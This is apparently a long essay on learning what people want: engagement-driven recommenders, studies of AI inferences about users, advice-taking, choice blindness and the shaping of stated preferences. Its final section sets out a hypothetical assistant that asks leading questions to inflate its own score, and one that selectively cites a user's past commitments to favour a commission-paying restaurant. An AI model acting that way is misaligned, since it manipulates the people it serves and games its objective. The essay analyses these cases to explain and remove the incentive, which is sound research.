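A model that could predict exactly what a person will do might still serve them badly, because people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

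In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. Suppose Ruth opens a video app after dinner. Each video is worth v to her thoughtful self until she has had enough, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. Watching a video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive self complicates things. With probability p, a video is so moreish that she goes straight on to the next one, whether or not she has had enough. On average:

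videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time she still wants to watch, and the second covers the time she keeps watching only on impulse. If the value would be negative, her thoughtful self doesn't open the app.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants to watch about five videos. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

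| Chance that a video is moreish (p) | Average number watched | Value of the visit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that takes viewing as a sign of what Ruth wants will keep raising p and see her watch more and more until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

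The company could also get her to watch ten videos by making them interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.9 and p is 0, she watches ten on average and the visit is worth 10 to her. The company sees the same average number of videos in both cases.

Unlike Gorman and Armstrong's harmful recommenders, which were optimised for views, the company in this model wants Ruth to be happy. It harms her because it assumes her behaviour shows what she wants. Removing everything moreish wouldn't necessarily help, since the most gripping videos may also be the ones she values most. If value rises with moreishness, increasing p can make her better off up to a point, beyond which further increases make her worse off.

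The model depends on treating the thoughtful self's preferences as the ones that count. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the number of videos someone watches can't justify it. The assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets most of their evenings online, but someone else may be happy to spend an evening watching silly videos and say otherwise only because it sounds better.

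### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with self-reports on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm picked tweets by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

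Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its feed as a whole contained more hostility towards people's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed.

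Overall, predicting engagement gave people roughly what they said they wanted, except in politics. The effects are small, and they don't prove that what people said was right. Some participants may have enjoyed the angry tweets and been reluctant to admit it. But the disagreement shows that time spent on the site is a poor substitute for asking people what they want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that people said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform with millions to choose from might therefore find civil political tweets that people would welcome. Even so, giving people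 what they say they want might reinforce what they already believe.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

A model can be trained to predict what people would ideally like to read, not only what they will click on. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained separate models to predict each kind of answer from people's reactions to other posts.

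In the main experiment, new participants reacted to 42 posts, and one of the models then recommended an article they hadn't seen. Both models did better on every measure than the random articles given to a control group. The most useful comparison is among the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the actual model a celebrity paternity scandal. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred a random one. All figures except those in the first row are ratings from 1 to 7.

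| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service that based its recommendations on their ideal preferences. A company that chose between the two models by clicks would have picked the one people later said they valued less.

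The experiment also shows that a learned model and a self-report don't have to be competing alternatives. Khambatta and colleagues used people's reactions to posts to predict how those people would have answered a question if asked. The result depended on which question the model had learned to answer.

But the ideal preferences here are people's quick answers to a question about what they would ideally read, so they are closer to meta-preferences than to what Railton's fully informed adviser would want. People may also say they feel better off after an article on personal finance because they think they ought to. The researchers asked straight after one article and didn't check whether anyone's finances improved. Someone who wanted to relax might reasonably prefer the scandal article, which people did enjoy more.

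Later researchers have tried this with whole feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that reorders people's Twitter feeds by values they hold. In one experiment, 141 people compared such feeds with Twitter's own ranking and said which contained more content reflecting a given value. This tests whether people can recognise the value in the feed, not whether they are better off with it.

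*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in these feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in an ordinary feed. Feeds that people specified by hand, without an interview, had no significant advantage over the ordinary one. People may therefore need help saying what they want, as Ellis and Huang's participants did with their prompts.

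The interview also seems to have affected how people judged what they saw. Those who had been interviewed gave lower ratings to every feed, including the ordinary one, perhaps because the interview had made them think harder about what they wanted. Even a model that had learned their earlier ratings perfectly would have overestimated how much they would approve of the ordinary feed after half an hour's thought.

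## Whether people accept being told what they want

Even if Ruth's assistant can predict better than Ruth what she will enjoy, it has to persuade her, and she may answer "no!", as the person does in Armstrong's scene. Researchers have recently shown people a language model's account of them and recorded their reactions. Older experiments in psychology and economics help explain why some people accept correction and others don't.

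### An AI fills in the questionnaire

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend, with no instructions to ask about values. The participants had an average age of 23, and each sent about 159 messages on topics such as work, dinner and computer games.

They also completed a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of its 57 items describes something a person might find important, such as being wealthy, and respondents rate how well it fits them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three items measure each of 19 values. An AI then read each person's chats and answered the same items for them.

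In interviews, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the AI's. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the AI's chart could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. The AI matched 30% of participants' answers exactly and came within a point of 64%. The 64% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 4 would come within a point of every 3, 4 and 5.

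The researchers then showed participants the AI's reasons for each answer. Where the AI disagreed with a participant, the researchers asked the participant whether it had found a blind spot or made an error. The table gives some of the replies.

| What the item describes as important | Person's answer | AI's answer | How the person explained the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | She cares about it but does little for the cause |
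| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | He realised that he never thinks about it |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | The AI had read too much into a cheap kebab he had for lunch |
| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | The AI had mistaken her shyness for worry about what others think |
| Having power over people | 2 | 5 | The AI had mistaken his curiosity about people for a wish to control them |

Some participants blamed the questionnaire or the way they had filled it in. One had misread the items about leadership, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. A PhD student said he had talked himself into a flattering account of his career choice, while his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat".

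The same student's answer about a secure country is more worrying. He had never discussed the subject with Day, so the AI inferred that he didn't care about it. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But people can care about their country's security without discussing it with a chatbot. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output too readily.

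By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though only five had preferred its chart. People can evidently think that AI understands human values without thinking it knows their own better than they do. Yun and colleagues warn that the AI's explanations may have made people more accepting. Everyone saw these explanations, so the study can't show how many would have agreed without them.

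### Accurate but unwelcome

People sometimes object to an inference they know is true. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Nearly all of the users rated 12 of these inferences, six they had picked and six the tool had classified as especially sensitive.

The 18 participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences accurate, and they were more often curious than upset. Still, 14 of them found at least one inference uncomfortable. Twenty-two inferences were both wrong and uncomfortable. For example, the tool treated a detail from a job description that someone had pasted in as a fact about that person. Another 15 were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records connected with a participant's gender identity.

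By these figures, people were uncomfortable with about two thirds of the inferences they judged wrong, but only 9% of those they judged accurate. They seem to have minded errors more than the system having accurate information about them. They also objected to some accurate inferences because they saw no point in the system having them. One woman accepted the tool's inference about how she plans things, but couldn't see what use ChatGPT would have for it.

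People who were uncomfortable with a wrong inference wanted to correct it. After the tool mistook one participant's single request for a habit, she wished she could reply, "chat, you're wrong". When an inference was accurate but unwelcome, people wanted to restrict who could use it and for what. An assistant that lowered its confidence after every objection would therefore make some of its estimates worse. For example, Ruth might say "I don't want to talk about my father's hearing" even if the assistant is right about it.

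Participants found intrusive inferences much harder to accept when they were also surprising. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was 3.17 for intrusive inferences they expected and 1.74 for those that surprised them. Participants often wanted to know how the system could have made such inferences. The tool let them trace each one to the messages behind it, which they used to decide what to correct and what to restrict.

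Participants were also more comfortable with ChatGPT using an inference to improve later conversations (average comfort 3.75) than with outside tools using it to take actions for them (2.34). One participant wanted to approve such actions himself, at least at first.

Most of these inferences didn't contradict anything the person had said, which makes them easier to accept than a correction of Ruth's order. Participants also judged for themselves which inferences were accurate, so we can't tell from the study how often they rejected a true one.

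### When somebody else knows better

Researchers can check who was right about what a person would enjoy by comparing each prediction with how much the person then enjoys it. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this with jokes in *Making sense of recommendations*. Jokes should favour people over machines, since friends and couples know a good deal about each other's sense of humour.

According to *It's No Joke*, a summary of the research, the study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. People saw how their partner had rated a few of the jokes and predicted their partner's ratings of others. A recommender system with no understanding of the jokes made the same predictions from patterns in many people's ratings. It was right about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for the people.

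The recommender system was slightly but consistently better at recommending jokes than strangers, friends and family were. People were still averse to relying on it, partly because they thought a human's way of recommending jokes was easier to understand. In a later experiment by Yeomans and colleagues, people who received a fuller explanation of how the system worked were more willing to use it.

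Friends and spouses are still outsiders, and Ruth may think she has an advantage over all of them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested people's forecasts about themselves in two experiments, reported in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In the first, a woman at university was about to go on a five-minute speed date. She saw either the man's profile and photograph or a report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him, and then predicted how much she would enjoy the date.

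The other woman's report cut the 25 women's average prediction error by about half. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, where 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Gilbert said in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that people who want to predict how much they will enjoy something are "better off knowing how much someone else enjoyed it".

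Participants and independent judges expected the opposite, that a description of the event would be more useful than a stranger's reaction. Time magazine reported that people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate these had been. Similarly, Ellis and Huang found that people were poor at choosing between an AI that used their choices and one that used their prompt.

The other woman knew nothing about the person making the forecast. Her report helped because both women were reacting to the same man, and people often react similarly. This is much like the previous section's result, where other people's average answers beat the digital twins. Ruth might therefore learn more about a restaurant from last night's diners than from its menu. But a five-minute date is unfamiliar, and Ruth has far more experience of her own evenings out. Neither experiment shows that a stranger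 would predict those better than she does.

### Why people hold out

Psychologists have a simple measure of how far someone follows advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth expects her enjoyment of a quiet restaurant to be 40 out of 100. Her assistant predicts 80, and she changes her estimate to 52. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so her weight on the advice is 0.3. Someone who ignores advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a weight of 1.

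In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger had people estimate things such as the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's estimates. People gave their own estimates considerably more weight than the adviser's, which typically get a weight of around 0.3 in such experiments. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, giving reasons should help, as it did with the jokes.

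Discounting advice often reduces accuracy only slightly. If Ruth's errors and the assistant's are independent and equally large on average, the best weight for her to give its advice is 0.5, which would halve her expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 would still reduce that error to 58% of what it would be without advice. But if the assistant's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, which would reduce the error to 20%, while a weight of 0.3 would reduce it only to 51%. People who discount all advice by about the same amount therefore lose the most accuracy when the adviser is much better than they are.

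Ruth can also accept part of a correction without changing what she does. If she rates her expected enjoyment of the lively restaurant at 60 out of 100, and the correction raises her rating for the quiet one from 40 to 52, she will still book the lively one. An assistant that looked only at her bookings would conclude that she had ignored the correction.

People also resist because they think they are unusual. *Time* gave this explanation for the resistance in Gilbert's experiments, and Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested a similar idea in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They found that people were reluctant to use medical AI because they feared it would overlook what was distinctive about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant, and the reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised.

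This should help an assistant that has read years of Ruth's messages. But the researchers changed people's minds by changing the description, and a description can be misleading. The digital twins with full personal profiles were hardly more accurate than those with 14 demographic facts, yet "based on everything you have told us" sounds much more convincing than "based on your age and income". The more convincing wording might lead Ruth to drop a sensible objection.

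Sometimes people resist because they dislike being pushed. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose something, they want that freedom back, and the option can become more attractive. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found that when experts or software gave unsolicited advice that contradicted people's first impressions of a product, some people ignored the advice and deliberately did the opposite.

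Reactance can make the weight on advice negative. If Ruth hears the prediction of 80 and lowers her own estimate from 40 to 30, the weight is −0.25. More evidence may not help, because she isn't objecting to a lack of evidence, and a longer argument may feel like more pressure. Telling her "You really prefer quiet places" is especially likely to provoke reactance, since she didn't ask for it and it contradicts her on a subject she considers her own.

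All this can be worse when the adviser is a machine. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reviews research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. People also prefer algorithms that advise to ones that decide, and they are most averse to an algorithm when the alternative is an expert or someone close to them. When an assistant corrects Ruth about her own tastes, the alternative is her own judgment. If she follows its advice once and has a dull evening, she may not follow it again, even if it is right nine times out of ten.

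Letting people adjust a model's forecasts, even slightly, can greatly reduce this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, and even two points on a 100-point scale made the model more popular.

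These people were forecasting strangers' scores, so they may have cared less about control than Ruth does when it's her own evening. The result also suggests that a company might trick users into accepting far more of its recommendations by adding a slider that barely changes them. Real control over a booking would have to include being able to reject the suggestion altogether.

### When people revise their choices

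People are more willing to admit a mistake when the conflict is between two of their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules that economists consider rational. One is that removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your choice. If Ruth picks the Italian restaurant from a list of three, she should still pick it after one of the other two closes.

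For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose themselves. Their decision could affect their pay. About 85% let the rule decide. To check that people weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers also included opposite rules, such as one that would make Ruth abandon the Italian restaurant once the other one closed. Only about 10% chose these.

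Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 from a list of three lotteries, but prefer a 40% chance of $6 when offered only those two. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had endorsed and broken next to the choices that broke it, with a neutral note that following the rule would have led to different choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

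| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left both as they were | 37% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a standard rule, they usually decided that the choice had been the mistake. They changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing an option, but in only 29% of conflicts with the rule that they should take a plainly better lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may have had trouble seeing how some rules applied, and that some may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired.

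A larger online experiment with 500 people was less encouraging. It tested only one of the standard rules, independence, and its opposite. Under independence, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. When people had endorsed this rule but made choices that broke it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases. The figure was also 31% for the opposite rule, so some people may just have been deferring to whichever rule they were shown.

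Participants also took a test of whether they stop to question tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with the independence rule, those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. People who think harder about a conflict may be less likely to assume that the rule is right.

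Paul Slovic had already tried to talk students out of their preference reversals when, in 1974, he and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary choices that could break a principle closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same whenever certain tickets are drawn, those tickets shouldn't affect which bet you choose. Each person then read an argument for the choices they hadn't made and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

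A more recent replication with 147 people and real money shows how such a result can arise. Of the 60 people who broke the principle at first, 32 followed it after reading an argument for it. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading an opposing argument, nearly all in the way that argument recommended. The share who broke the principle stayed at about 41%, although many individuals changed their minds.

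The figures give little support to the idea that people accept correction from their own commitments but resist outside arguments. Just over half of those who broke the principle in the replication followed it after reading an outside argument, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts with independence. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other counts conflicts, and some people might have chosen differently the second time without any argument. But the replication also gave people who followed the principle a reason to break it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did nothing similar.

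An assistant that argued only for quiet restaurants would see some users move towards them, but it would learn little about how many would have moved the other way if it had argued for lively ones. There is also little evidence on how people respond to having their preferences challenged. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) found only a handful of experiments testing whether people regard breaking the axioms of choice under risk as a mistake or do it on purpose.

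### How Ruth's assistant could raise it

Suppose Ruth told her assistant in June not to book anywhere her father can't follow the conversation. On Friday she asks for a table at a lively restaurant and mentions that he is coming. The assistant could show her both instructions and ask which to follow. She might change the booking, decide that the June rule was too strict, or keep the rule but make an exception because her father loves the food.

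This gives her a reason she can check and leaves the decision to her. It is also less likely to provoke reactance than "you really prefer quiet places", because the assistant doesn't claim to know which instruction reflects what she wants. Her old bookings couldn't serve the same purpose, because they show what she did, and she may never have endorsed any rule that they fit. If she has no settled preference, the assistant may have no commitment to remind her of.

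Giving people reasons and control should make them more accepting in other cases too, but neither of the 2026 studies randomly assigned who got them. Yun and colleagues showed everyone the AI's explanations, and Monteiro and colleagues let everyone inspect the evidence. The best evidence for this effect therefore comes from older experiments with simpler software, on subjects such as jokes and test scores. People might respond differently to a fluent assistant that has talked to them every day for a year.

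Yun and colleagues worry that such an assistant would be too persuasive, and recommend adding some friction. The assistant could ask people what they think before giving its own view, give reasons for and against its conclusion, and show how uncertain it is. If Ruth has already said how she expects the evening to go, she can compare that with the prediction. But the extra questions may annoy her if she only wants to book a table.

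The assistant would also have to choose which of Ruth's commitments to mention. In years of messages, it could probably find one to support almost any restaurant, including the one that pays it the highest commission. She might have said in March that she wanted to try new places, in May that she was spending too much, and in June that her father couldn't hear. If the assistant reminds her only of what she said in March, it is giving her a reason of her own that somebody else selected.

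## Whether accepting a correction shows that it was right

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant tells her that she prefers quiet restaurants, and after a moment she says she thinks so too. Her agreement may seem to show that the model was right, because she knows things about her own tastes that nobody else does and has given up her own opinion to agree with a machine.

A person's agreement with a correction is good evidence that it was right only if they would probably have refused a wrong one. Suppose the model is right half the time, and people accept 90% of its correct corrections and 20% of its wrong ones. When someone accepts, the probability that the model is right rises from 50% to about 82%. If people accept 80% of the wrong ones, it rises only to about 53%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how readily people accept false accounts of themselves, which psychologists have been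 testing since the 1940s.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

The psychologist Bertram Forer had the 39 students in his introductory class fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, 1949). A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Apart from the names, the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

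The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Thirty-four gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was about 4.3. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4 as a measure of personality.

Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description that fits almost everyone as an accurate account of oneself. The students may have been right that the statements described them, since most people are critical of themselves at times, but they were wrong to credit the questionnaire, which wasn't used to write the sketch. Forer argued that a client's agreement is weak evidence that a method works unless the method makes different predictions about different people.

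Ruth would probably agree that she likes some atmosphere but hates having to shout, and so would most other diners. A language model could easily produce corrections like this because much of what it gets right about Ruth may be true of people in general, as with the digital twins.

Asking people later whether they had agreed may not help either. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered giving it a lower rating.

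### Defending a choice you didn't make

The Barnum effect doesn't explain why Ruth would accept "you really prefer quiet places", which is specific and contradicts what she said. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people who have just made a specific choice notice when somebody misrepresents it.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

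Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Swaps between faces that looked less alike were no easier to spot. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

Most participants explained why they had picked a face they had in fact rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Others seemed to be describing their original choice; one praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. According to The Psychologist, Johansson's interviews with participants convinced him that they hadn't just been afraid to say something was odd.

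The swaps also affected later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people went through a similar set of pairs twice. The second time, they repeated 93.3% of their real choices but only 56.6% of the ones the experimenter had swapped. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. A machine that checked its false record by asking people to choose again would therefore often have found that their new choice matched it.

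People have little at stake when they choose between two strangers' faces. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran the same kind of test with political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people in Sweden marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of elementary schools to the national government. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, without being told that the tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale.

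People accepted 52% of the moved answers as their own. They were most likely to correct answers that had been both extreme and confident. The researchers asked about the same proposals after a few minutes and again after about a week. The table shows how often people's new answers were on the opposite side from their original ones.

| Original answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
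| Moved, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Moved, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Left alone | 11% | 12% |

The first row exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept moved answers on subjects they were less sure about, and those opinions might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the moved answers, since the tablet picked them at random. On a 100-point scale, moving an answer shifted people's opinions towards the false answer by about 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 points after a week.

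The change was larger when people had explained why they held the false opinion. A second experiment with 232 people found the same. So if an assistant, as a way of being considerate, asks Ruth to explain why she might prefer quiet places, she may become surer that she does, whether or not it is true.

Choice blindness also affects the judgements that developers use to train AI. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written answers, as workers do for RLHF. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the chosen one and asked why it was better. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps.

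Some of the people who stayed silent may have noticed the trick, since nine never objected during the task but described it afterwards. Wu points out that whether they noticed doesn't matter to a company that records only the final choice, because it gets the same false data either way. It matters for Ruth, though, because she may let a correction pass when she can't be bothered to argue, and an assistant that counts this as agreement will become more confident without good reason.

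Wu also trained two scoring models on data with some of the choices deliberately reversed. Reversing about a sixth of the choices for one model and a third for the other halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. The usual accuracy test barely revealed this. The smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the choices were reversed. Nobody knows how often such errors occur in real training data.

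### When people see the prediction first

An assistant may influence what people say about their tastes just by showing them its prediction. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film recommendation site to rate films they had rated before. Without a prediction, people were fairly consistent. When the site displayed a supposed prediction one star above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move towards it. Users could tell to some extent that something was wrong with a system that showed altered predictions, but those predictions still influenced them.

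These users might have forgotten exactly how much they had liked each film. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) by having people rate television programmes and jokes when they watched or read them. False predictions moved these ratings too. With the jokes, the effect grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had moved the prediction. The effect was weaker when people had reason to doubt the system's reliability.

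When people shift their answers toward a prediction, a poor model can look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth would give a film three stars if nobody had told her what to expect. The system shows her a prediction of four, and she gives the film three and a half. The measured error is now half a star instead of one, although the system has learned nothing about her. If it then trains on her answer, it will predict a little too high for similar films as well.

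People can be swayed even about what they are currently feeling. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues gave people feedback from a sensor that measures tiny changes in sweating, which can accompany many different emotions. They told some people that the readings showed stress and others that they showed engagement. These labels strongly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Some participants overrode their own judgement because they thought the sensor could detect something they couldn't.

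The participants had ways of testing the sensor but still tended to defer to it. Ruth might defer to her assistant in the same way if she thinks years of messages reveal something about her that she can't see. Sometimes they will, but believing this would lead her to accept the wrong corrections too.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

People's accounts of themselves can also change after talking to an AI that isn't trying to correct them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without promoting any values or recommending a decision. The other 50 read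 a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

After each dilemma, everyone answered a third of the Schwartz questionnaire on what is important to them. People who had just talked with an AI gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, depending on the AI, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

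Most of the change came from people rating things like success and power as more important, not from a drop in concern for others. How favourably they rated the AI didn't predict how much their ratings changed. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time spent thinking.

In an experiment presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, talking to a chatbot changed how people saw their own personalities. Rahman and colleagues say these views moved towards the chatbot's traits. Someone who had just talked to a very agreeable chatbot might therefore be more willing to accept that they are agreeable.

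The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements. Five minutes with it shifted those judgements for two weeks, whereas neutral conversations had no effect. The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that intent alone explains the difference in duration. But either effect could last long enough to make Ruth's answer unreliable evidence if an assistant asks her at the end of a conversation to confirm its account of her values.

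### Why a system might cause agreement

In most of these experiments, the software had no incentive to influence people's answers, but a system that gets its goal from such answers can have one.

Suppose Ruth's assistant thinks she is equally likely to want a quiet table or a lively one. It scores 10 for satisfying a wish for a quiet table, because those are easy to get, but only 4 for satisfying a wish for a lively one, because good lively tables are scarce. The assistant will ask Ruth which she wants, treat her answer as true and act on it.

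The answer "quiet" scores 10 and the other answer scores 4. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, for an average score of 7. A leading question, such as "You'd like to be able to hear each other, wouldn't you?", gets "quiet" 90% of the time, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. An assistant that maximizes its score will therefore ask the leading question.

Ruth doesn't get the extra 2.4 points. Suppose everyone answers the neutral question truthfully, while the leading question makes four fifths of the people who want a lively table say "quiet". If a table of the wrong kind is worth nothing to Ruth, the leading question leaves her worse off on average.

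| Question | Chance that she says "quiet" | Assistant's score if it takes her answer as true | Average value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 90% | 9.4 | 5.4 |

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong lists other ways a system could influence an answer. It could ask when people are tired, use ambiguous words, or choose examples that will lead it to the general rule it is aiming for. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several, but fewer would push someone in front of the train to stop it. A system could learn quite different moral rules depending on which case it asked about.

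A company that tries many wordings and keeps the ones users most often agree with may well end up with leading questions, even if nobody intended it.

### Removing the incentive

Armstrong's condition is that no action of the system may change the answer it expects to reach:

E[P(u | a)] = P(u), for every want u and every action a

P(u) is the probability the system now gives to u being what the person wants, and E[P(u | a)] is the probability it expects to give, on average, after taking action a. The neutral question satisfies the condition because it is equally likely to move the probability of "quiet" from 50% to 0% or to 100%, so the average is still 50%. The leading question violates the condition because the assistant expects to end up at 90%. The condition therefore lets a system learn from people without letting it gain by choosing what it learns.

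An assistant that understood the effect of its own question would satisfy the condition. It would know that many people who say "quiet" are just agreeing with its suggestion, so that answer would raise the probability that the person wants quiet only to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. The answer "lively" would lower it to 0. The average is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 0 = 50%, as before. This assistant would expect to score 5.4 with the leading question and 7 with the neutral one, so it would ask the neutral one.

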